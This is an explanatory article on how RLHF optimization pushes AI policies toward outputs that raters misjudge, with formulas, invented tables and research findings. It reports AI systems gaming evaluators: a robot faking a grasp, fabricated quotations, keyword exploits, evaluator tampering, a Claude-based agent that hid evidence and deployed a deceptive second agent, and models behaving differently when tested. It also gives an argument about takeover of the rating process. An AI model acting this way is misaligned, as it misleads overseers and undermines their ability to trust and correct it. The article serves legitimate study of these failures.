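# How optimization pushes AI policies toward outputs their evaluators misjudge

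## How human ratings become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognize a good result but nobody can write a formula for one, such as giving a helpful reply, summarizing a text fairly, or making a simulated robot do a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could train modern neural networks with a manageable amount of human time, and it became famous in 2022 with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer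 is right.

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The *base policy* is the same model before this training. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the outputs, which can be a person (a *rater*), a second model, or a suite of software tests. Evaluators make more mistakes on some outputs than on others, so training that rewards high scores can push the policy toward outputs that its evaluator overrates.

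### From samples to a trained policy

The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers give it a prompt, sample two or more outputs and ask a rater which is best. They mostly ask for choices instead of scores because scores proved unreliable. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare two things more consistently than they score one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that scores on a ten-point scale drifted during training as raters got used to the changing policy.

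*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example of a rater choosing between two answers. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The dataset records that preference, but not whether the rater knew the right name, liked the caveat, or mistook length for carefulness.

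People are too slow to score every output that training produces, so developers fit a *reward model* to predict their choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that gives a single number. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

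Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected outputs, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores predict an even split between raters, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring output, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself.

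When raters are divided, the formula produces a small gap in scores, but it can't correct for an error that most of them share. If 90% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming that raters answer at random in 10% of comparisons. This accounts for lapses in attention that are equally likely on every pair, but not for a shared bias toward one kind of output.

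Now the policy itself can change. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in the classic recipe proximal policy optimization (PPO), draws outputs from the policy, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The full objective also contains a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

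The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over outputs sampled from $\pi$, of the log of the ratio between each output's probability under $\pi$ and under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured in nats. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model's scores become unreliable on texts far from those it was trained on, so the policy can get high scores for poor outputs. In one run without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues used a positive-sentiment classifier as the reward, and the policy wrote strings of cheerful words with no grammar.

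The penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the base policy but doesn't prevent it, and it can be small. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.1, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the base policy's outputs. An output that had become ten times more likely was then penalized by $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23, which is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. If the reward model overrates the output even modestly, that is enough to offset the penalty.

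People never see most of the outputs that shape the policy. In the same experiments, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human choices, while the policy trained on two million of its own outputs. Some developers have since repeated the whole cycle with new labels, and others use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. The human judgments can also predate the policy they help train. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from 2026, does this by taking all its preference rewards from an open, ready-made reward model.

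### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that RLHF conflates. In one of the paper's tasks, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The developers want the answer to be correct, but a rater can only give a judgment of it, reached within three minutes. Training then uses a third quantity, the score from a reward model that predicts such judgments.

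Suppose the policy picks the wrong answer and supports it with a quotation that isn't in the passage. The rater has no time to search 5,000 tokens, finds the quotation apt and approves. A reward model trained on many approvals of well-supported arguments gives the response a high score, correctly predicting the rater's approval even though the answer is wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) makes the general point that reward models learn from human approval rather than from the truth, so a policy can exploit the difference.

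A reward model can also give a high score to gibberish that any rater would reject. Wen and colleagues consider this less harmful than output that deceives raters, because people who see gibberish will notice and discard it, whereas they won't catch the deception.

Counting such mistakes requires a *gold label*, the best available verdict on an output, which comes from a known answer or from experts without time limits. In the reading task, three to five people with no time limit settled the correct answer. Gold labels are less reliable in other tasks. In the *Fine-Tuning* paper, two authors each picked the best of four summaries and agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

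Once we have gold labels, we can place every verdict in one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 100 outputs of a base policy.

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Rater rejects | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *rater error rate* is the share of all outputs on which the verdict differs from the gold label: 12 + 12 out of 100, or 24%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves: 12 out of 40, or 30%. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is a separate measure: 12 out of 60, or 20%. Among the wrong outputs, training reinforces the false positives because they earn a reward.

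### When the policy changes what the evaluator sees

Every percentage in that table describes one policy's outputs. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when the mix of inputs changes but the correct verdict on each input stays the same. For example, if someone tests a spelling checker on newspaper articles and then uses it on medical notes, the correct spelling of each word stays the same but the mix of words changes, so the accuracy measured on newspapers no longer applies.

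In RLHF, the evaluator judges the policy's own outputs, so training that changes the policy also changes the mix of cases the evaluator has to judge. Suppose that, of the 40 wrong outputs in the invented counts, 30 contain plain mistakes, of which the rater approves 3, and 10 contain fabricated evidence, of which the rater approves 9. Training then changes the policy so that 10 of its wrong outputs contain plain mistakes and 30 contain fabricated evidence. The rater approves each kind at the same rate as before, which means 1 of the 10 and 27 of the 30. The false positive rate rises from 30% to 70%, the rater error rate from 24% to 40%, and the number of approved outputs from 60 to 76, while the number of correct outputs stays at 60.

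No rater became more careless in this example. A policy in training moves toward whatever its evaluator overrates, whereas medical notes do not come to contain more of the words that the spelling checker gets wrong. An exact formula gives the size of the policy's shift from the scores, and researchers can express that shift for each output as a density ratio, the new probability divided by the old.

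This shift affects the reward model as well as the rater. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. It reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The reward model's score kept climbing while the real game score collapsed.

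A reward model can fail even when the ratings it learns from contain no errors. In a test on the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, from a program that used the true reward and made no mistakes. The reward model still captured only part of the goal. In some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps prevent this because the reward model then learns from the policy's current outputs. It doesn't help with outputs that raters misjudge, because raters make the same mistake in the new comparisons.

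### Two early cases

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The policy learned to place the robot's manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The example appears in this announcement but not in the accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues.

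A real grasp and a false one looked alike from the raters' viewpoint, so more labels from that viewpoint or more diligent raters would have confirmed the error. The developers helped raters by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easy to judge. The case shows that a policy can end up exploiting a rater's blind spot, but OpenAI gave no counts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

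In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. The trained policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons.

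In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with the raters, judging the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought the raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by following a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

Copying was a fair sign of accuracy among the outputs that raters first saw. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries were accurate. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries produced 8 accurate summaries for Reddit and 19 for news, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The policy may have copied simply because that is the easiest way to be accurate. But accuracy alone does not explain why raters also ranked copied text above accurate human summaries. In comparisons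 with the trained policy, they even slightly preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences, choosing it 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

The 96% is misleading on its own because it came from the same pool of raters whose choices had trained the policy. Ziegler and colleagues themselves called this way of testing "perilous", since it shows that training has satisfied the raters, not that the raters were right. They used their own reading of the summaries in place of a gold label, which for overall quality meant relying on judgment rather than measurement. A follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), kept the method and used a large new set of high-quality comparisons. Its raters also preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones, as the earlier raters had with the copying policy, so the two projects differ in how well their raters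 judged, not in whether raters approved.

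## How optimization moves a policy toward evaluator errors

RLHF's training objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the base policy. For any fixed set of scores, one policy maximizes this objective, and a short formula gives its probabilities exactly. We can use the formula to work out which outputs gain probability during training and by how much, including outputs the evaluator overrates.

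### The policy that maximizes the objective

Take a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the score of output $y$, and write $\beta$ for $1/\tau$, the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and so more optimization pressure. The policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

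We can check this by solving the formula for the score, which gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\ln \frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \ln Z\big)$, and substituting that into the objective. The objective for any policy $\pi$ then equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

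The density ratio of an output is therefore $e^{\beta r(y)}/Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every output to a prompt, the relative probability of two outputs changes only with the difference in their scores. If one output scores higher than another by $d$, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{\beta d}$. At $\beta = 10$, a difference of 0.1 gives a factor of 2.7 and a difference of 0.5 gives 148.

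The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores. In OpenAI's 2019 news-summary experiment, $\beta$ was 10 and the scores had a standard deviation of 1, so the ideal policy would favour an output that scored one standard deviation higher than another by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the formula as an idealization. It describes a policy that can set the probability of each output separately, after training has converged. Algorithms such as PPO are meant to reach this result, but a real network has limited capacity and a real run has limited compute, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its exact size.

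### When a flaw spreads

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an output has some flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under a policy is then the share of its outputs that have the flaw. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes this share by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\big)$$

The result follows because the new share is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$ and $Z$ is the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$, so subtracting the old share leaves the covariance divided by $Z$. A flaw therefore spreads when it is overrepresented among high-scoring outputs. The right-hand side uses only averages over the base policy's outputs, so in principle a developer could compute the change before training starts.

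Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, and in their experiments the rule correctly predicted whether selection would increase it. But $g$ can stand for any property. If $g$ marks the outputs that raters misjudge, the identity gives the change in the rater error rate, which rises whenever those outputs have above-average weights $e^{\beta r}$.

For a yes-or-no flaw, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the share of base outputs with the flaw, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of outputs with and without the flaw. A flaw that never occurs under the base policy has $p = 0$ and can't spread in this idealized setting, because the formula only reweights outputs that already have some probability.

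Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the flaw spreads if flawed outputs have the higher average score. Under strong pressure, it can spread even if their average score is lower. Suppose every sound output scores 0.3, while 99% of flawed outputs score 0 and the other 1% score 1, for an average of 0.01. At $\beta = 5$, flawed outputs have an average weight of 2.5, against 4.5 for sound outputs, and the flaw becomes less common. At $\beta = 10$, the weights are 221 and 20, and the flaw spreads, entirely because of the rare outputs that scored 1. So even if a light training run reduces a flaw, a heavier run with the same reward model may not.

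Best-of-N works in much the same way, without any training. Let $U(y)$ be the share of base outputs that score no higher than $y$. If $y$ is one of the $N$ draws, it wins when the other $N-1$ all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. It could have come up in any of the $N$ draws, so its density ratio is $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, provided that no two outputs tie. The identity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(y),\, U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

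With $N = 16$, the top-scoring output becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes about 3 times as likely, and the median output is almost never selected. Only the ranking of the outputs matters, not the size of the top output's lead. The formula describes best-of-N exactly because best-of-N is a sampling procedure.

Whether a reward model scores flawed outputs higher on average depends on the training comparisons between flawed and sound outputs. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a Bradley–Terry model that fits perfectly, flawed outputs score higher if the log-odds of raters preferring them, averaged over these mixed pairs, is positive, and lower if it is negative. Flawed outputs can therefore win most of the comparisons and still score lower. Suppose raters prefer the flawed output by 60 to 40 on nine pairs out of ten, and the sound one by 99 to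 1 on the tenth. The flawed outputs win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about $-0.1$. Raters who catch a flaw only occasionally can thus still keep flawed outputs from scoring higher, if they are nearly unanimous when they do catch it.

### Plain and dense answers

An invented example shows how far a modest difference in scores can move a policy. The base policy gives two types of answer. A plain answer sets out a few steps that a rater can check. A dense answer is long and technical, and a rater with limited time can follow little of it.

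| | Plain | Dense | All base outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of base outputs | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Correct | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Raters approve, if correct | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Raters approve, if wrong | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Raters approve, overall | 61% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Rater error rate | 7% | 52% | 11.5% |

The last two rows follow from the ones above. For dense answers, raters approve 90% of the 30% that are correct and 70% of the 70% that are wrong, so they approve 27% + 49% = 76% of dense answers. They misjudge 52%, which is the 49% that are wrong but approved plus the 3% that are correct but rejected. The overall error rate is still only 11.5% because dense answers are rare.

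Now suppose developers fit a reward model that detects an answer's type but not whether the answer is correct. The best it can do is score each answer by the approval rate of its type, 0.61 for plain and 0.76 for dense. At $\beta = 10$, the difference of 0.15 multiplies the odds of a dense answer by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4.5:9, so 33% of answers are dense.

| | Base policy | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 20$ | $\beta = 30$ |
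|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense answers | 10% | 33% | 69% | 91% |
| Correct | 57% | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| Raters approve | 62.5% | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Rater error rate | 11.5% | 22% | 38% | 48% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Approval rises at every step while correctness falls. A developer who tracked only approval would think training was going well, and one who trusted the 11.5% would underestimate the true figure by a factor of four at $\beta = 30$. As in the earlier example with fabricated evidence, only the mix of outputs has changed.

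The optimization pressure in the table is mild. The type-based scores have a standard deviation of 0.045 on base outputs. If we rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1, as in the news-summary experiment, the strongest setting in the table would correspond to a $\beta$ of 1.35, compared with 10 in that experiment. Best-of-N produces similar shifts with few samples. It picks a dense answer whenever at least one of the $N$ draws is dense, which has probability $1 - 0.9^N$, or 34% for 4 draws, 69% for 11 and 91% for 23.

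The raters approve 95% of correct base outputs and only 20% of wrong ones, but the reward model discards most of that information by averaging the verdicts within each type. It retains the raters' leniency toward dense answers, which are mostly wrong. As a result, wrong base outputs have an average score of 0.634 and correct ones 0.618, so even the weakest optimization pressure favours wrong answers. A real reward model would also pick up some signs of correctness, which would favour correct answers.

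### When the same raters do less harm

Developers could instead have the raters judge every answer individually and keep only the approved ones. Out of 1,000 base outputs, the raters approve 625, of which 540 are correct. The share of correct answers rises from 57% to 86%, even though the raters are the same and still have the same bias toward dense answers.

The raters missed all 85 wrong answers that remain in the filtered set, and 49 of those are dense, although dense answers made up only a tenth of the original outputs. If the raters judged the set again in the same way, they would approve every answer.

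If the policy could raise or lower the probability of each answer separately, using the individual verdicts as the reward in training would lead to the same 86% under extreme optimization pressure. Training a neural network instead changes general tendencies, such as how long or how technical its answers are. It can also strengthen the tendency to be correct, but only if the policy has some way of getting the answer right.

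Suppose instead that the policy can produce a correct answer whenever that would raise its approval rate, and that raters approve 95% of plain correct answers, 90% of dense correct answers, 70% of dense wrong answers, and 10% of plain wrong answers. The policy then does best by giving plain correct answers. Raters still approve most dense wrong answers, but the policy gains nothing by exploiting that error.

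Most policies lie between these extremes. If training improved only the plain answers, they would earn more approval than the dense ones once about 78% of them were correct. If both types improved together, the threshold would be about 92%, because approval of dense answers would also rise. A policy that starts at 60% may never get that far, especially as it moves toward dense answers. Being correct raises a plain answer's approval by 85 percentage points but a dense answer's by only 20, so a policy gains less from being correct as it gives more dense answers.

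In experiments, too, it matters whether the policy can succeed honestly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, including one in which the policy could tamper with the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to tamper failed and it returned to solving the task, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

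### The objection that small errors should cost little

A natural objection is that training with a rater who is right 90% of the time should lose only about 10% of the benefit. Eli Tyre raised a version of it in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong. They were discussing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make systematic errors and that a powerful AI which perfectly maximized their ratings would kill them. Tyre accepted that a reward model would be wrong in some places and that "we would lose value in those places", but asked why this would be catastrophic.

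Wentworth replied that a reward model can be a little off as long as it is approximately correct everywhere. Wentworth thinks human ratings fail that test because they are far from what people want in many situations. Tyre answered that, at 20, he or she had tried to maximize the number of pages read per day and ended up reading lighter, quicker books. Light books had been available all along, as dense answers are in the invented example, so the measure failed because the mix of books shifted, not because Tyre faced an unfamiliar situation. Tyre eventually agreed that a roughly accurate measure is probably fine but one that is wildly wrong in some regions is a big problem.

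On any set of outputs, the approval rate and the share of correct answers can differ by at most the rater error rate on that set. For the base policy in the example, the approval rate is 62.5% and the share of correct answers is 57%, a gap of 5.5 points, which is within the error rate of 11.5%. At $\beta = 30$, the approval rate is 75% and the share of correct answers is 33%, a gap of 42 points, which is within the new error rate of 48%. The proportional reasoning is therefore valid if it uses the error rate on the trained policy's outputs, but the objection uses the rate from before training.

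Now suppose raters err on at most 10% of outputs of *every* type that the policy could adopt. The most approved type is then correct at a rate at most 10 points below its approval rate, and the most correct type has an approval rate at most 10 points below its rate of correctness. Optimizing for approval can therefore reduce correctness by at most 20 points compared with the best available type. Wentworth's "approximately correct everywhere" provides this guarantee, but an average error rate of 10% does not. The objection also applies when the policy barely changes. If no output becomes more than twice as likely, the rater error rate can at most double.

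The objection is also too pessimistic when a rater's errors are random. Suppose a rater is wrong 10% of the time, on correct and wrong outputs alike. Correct outputs then average a score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. At $\beta = 10$, this difference of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, so an ideal policy that started at 57% correct would end above 99.9%. The errors average out because every type of output is equally likely to be misjudged.

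Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result for GRPO, an algorithm that scores each output relative to others for the same prompt. They define $J$ as the evaluator's approval rate for correct outputs minus its approval rate for wrong ones. If the evaluator's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, the share of wrong outputs shrinks toward zero when $J$ is positive, stays the same when $J$ is zero, and grows when $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They saw the predicted reversal at $J = 0$ when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code. The theory also requires that the base policy sometimes gives a correct answer, since otherwise training has no correct answers to reinforce.

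In the plain-and-dense example, the raters' $J$ is 0.85 on plain answers, 0.20 on dense ones and 0.75 overall. Correctness falls even though all three values are positive. The raters' errors depend on the type of answer as well as its correctness, and the reward model reproduces only the part that depends on type.

Experiments with random errors mostly show small losses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs in which researchers deliberately corrupted unit-test verdicts. The best average reward during training was 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.869 with 30% of each. These are peak values from a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark although 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 76% without noise. But some real runs do worse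 than the theory predicts. A different model collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, and random errors also lower final accuracy when a KL penalty or a fixed budget limits training.

Errors that depend on the output can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where the researchers could always compute the right answer, and planted errors in the checker. Random errors only delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every output then earned a reward, and learning stalled.

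In two further versions, the checker approved any output that contained a certain keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word and otherwise reasoned much as before. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When the keyword was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model started writing Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and making up the output. Both keywords earned a full reward, but "python" led the model to answer in a way that was almost always wrong. Dense answers have a milder form of this problem in the invented example.

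The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse was possible even when the initial false positive rate was very low. They also compared a checker that made errors on only one side of the right answer with one that made them on both sides. The two-sided checker led to a plateau, while the one-sided checker led to collapse, even though the two-sided checker had a strictly higher error rate.

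False negatives are less dangerous because a policy can avoid them and still give correct answers. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. Some false positives are harmless too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming exercises whose tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other tests hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Training amplifies an error only if the policy can find and reproduce it.

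Nearly all of this evidence comes from automatic checkers, and 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the review used models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Human raters may differ from automatic checkers in degree, but their mistakes are rarely random. For example, the raters who preferred copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 experiment followed a rule that a policy could easily satisfy.

### Christiano's warning

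In November 2026 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the two researchers called RLHF a temporary fix, because it gives models an incentive to get high scores rather than to help people, and warned that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

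Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in the way, it hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent clearly deceived people to complete a task, which goes well beyond writing answers that a rater overrates, but the example doesn't show whether training on human ratings caused this behavior.

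In another of the lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can recognize when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, even accurate gold labels on test outputs may provide little evidence of how a model behaves in use.

The exponential formula supports the warning about gamed grading but not a forecast of takeover, which depends on how capable models become and on what they pursue outside training. Wentworth argued in the LessWrong dialogue that a model trained on ratings will probably come to pursue the ratings themselves, since this earns more reward wherever ratings and human wishes differ. A powerful model might then seize control of the rating process. Tyre objected that training would punish such behaviour, and that a model might learn not to harm people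 before it knew enough about the rating process to aim at it. Wentworth answered that a model with an accurate picture of its training could behave well there because bad behaviour would lower its ratings, and act differently once that was no longer true. Tyre found the argument plausible but was unsure how far to trust such predictions about future systems.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes an interview Christiano gave a few days after the lectures. Christiano expected better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

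## Which kinds of output raters misjudge

The plain-and-dense example began with known error rates for two types of answer. In practice, a developer has to find out which types raters get wrong, and can start by listing features that change a rater's verdict without making the output any more or less correct. Such a feature can raise the false positive rate or the *false negative rate*, the share of correct outputs that raters reject.

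We can't identify these features from vote counts alone, because a long answer may win votes by being better. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change how an answer looks without changing its conclusion.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had three language models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions. The models then explained each answer in nine styles, one for each combination of three lengths and three degrees of stated certainty. For each question, a participant saw one explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so differences in estimates between styles couldn't come from the answers.

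The 179 participants were more confident after long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model gave no reasons. But longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time on average, compared with 57% when the model gave no reasons and 50% for guessing. Their confidence rose for correct and wrong answers alike, so a rater who approves any answer that seems likely enough would approve more wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones as explanations get longer.

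Experts respond to length too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 realistic tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting counterarguments to an opponent's brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 outputs for each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", following prompts that asked for different degrees of depth, precision and four other qualities. For a given task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three against an expert-written rubric or chose the better output in each pair. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 choices.

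The lawyers preferred the higher-level output in 66.9% of their direct choices, but when they used a rubric, they scored it higher in only 54.2% of pairs. Choosing was also faster, at a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. These results seem to support the pairwise choices that RLHF relies on, but the higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always picking the longer text would have selected it far more often than the lawyers did.

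To test the role of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent output in each pair but had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

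A simple model divides the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the drop gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points, which leaves $Q = 7.0$. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it is associated with length, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%. The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else the lawyers cared about. The second assumption might be wrong, because a 3,000-word version might contain extra analysis that the lawyers would be right to prefer.

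Yang and colleagues stress that the link between length and quality may be inherent, since good legal work covers edge cases and details, which take space. The 66% therefore doesn't measure how much of the preference was mistaken. The study also can't provide false positive rates, because "excellent" describes the prompt that produced an output, and nobody established the correct verdict on each output. It does show that experienced lawyers' preferences can reverse when the weaker prompt produces the longer text.

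### Tone

In an early study of tone, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked whether each output contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves for comparison.

| Tone | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | Errors missed (at least) |
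|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two by assuming that every error the crowd workers reported was real. If some of their reports were false alarms, they missed even more errors, so the column is a rough lower bound on their false positive rate. This bound more than doubles from the cautious outputs to the assertive ones. Caution may also cause false negatives, since the crowd workers reported more errors in cautious outputs than in unmodified ones even though the researchers found fewer.

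These figures are imprecise because the researchers checked only 300 outputs across five versions. The percentages in the third column correspond to roughly 6, 12 and 14 outputs with errors. The instructions also changed content as well as tone, since cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed. For all three models, their participants were most confident when an explanation began with "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure".

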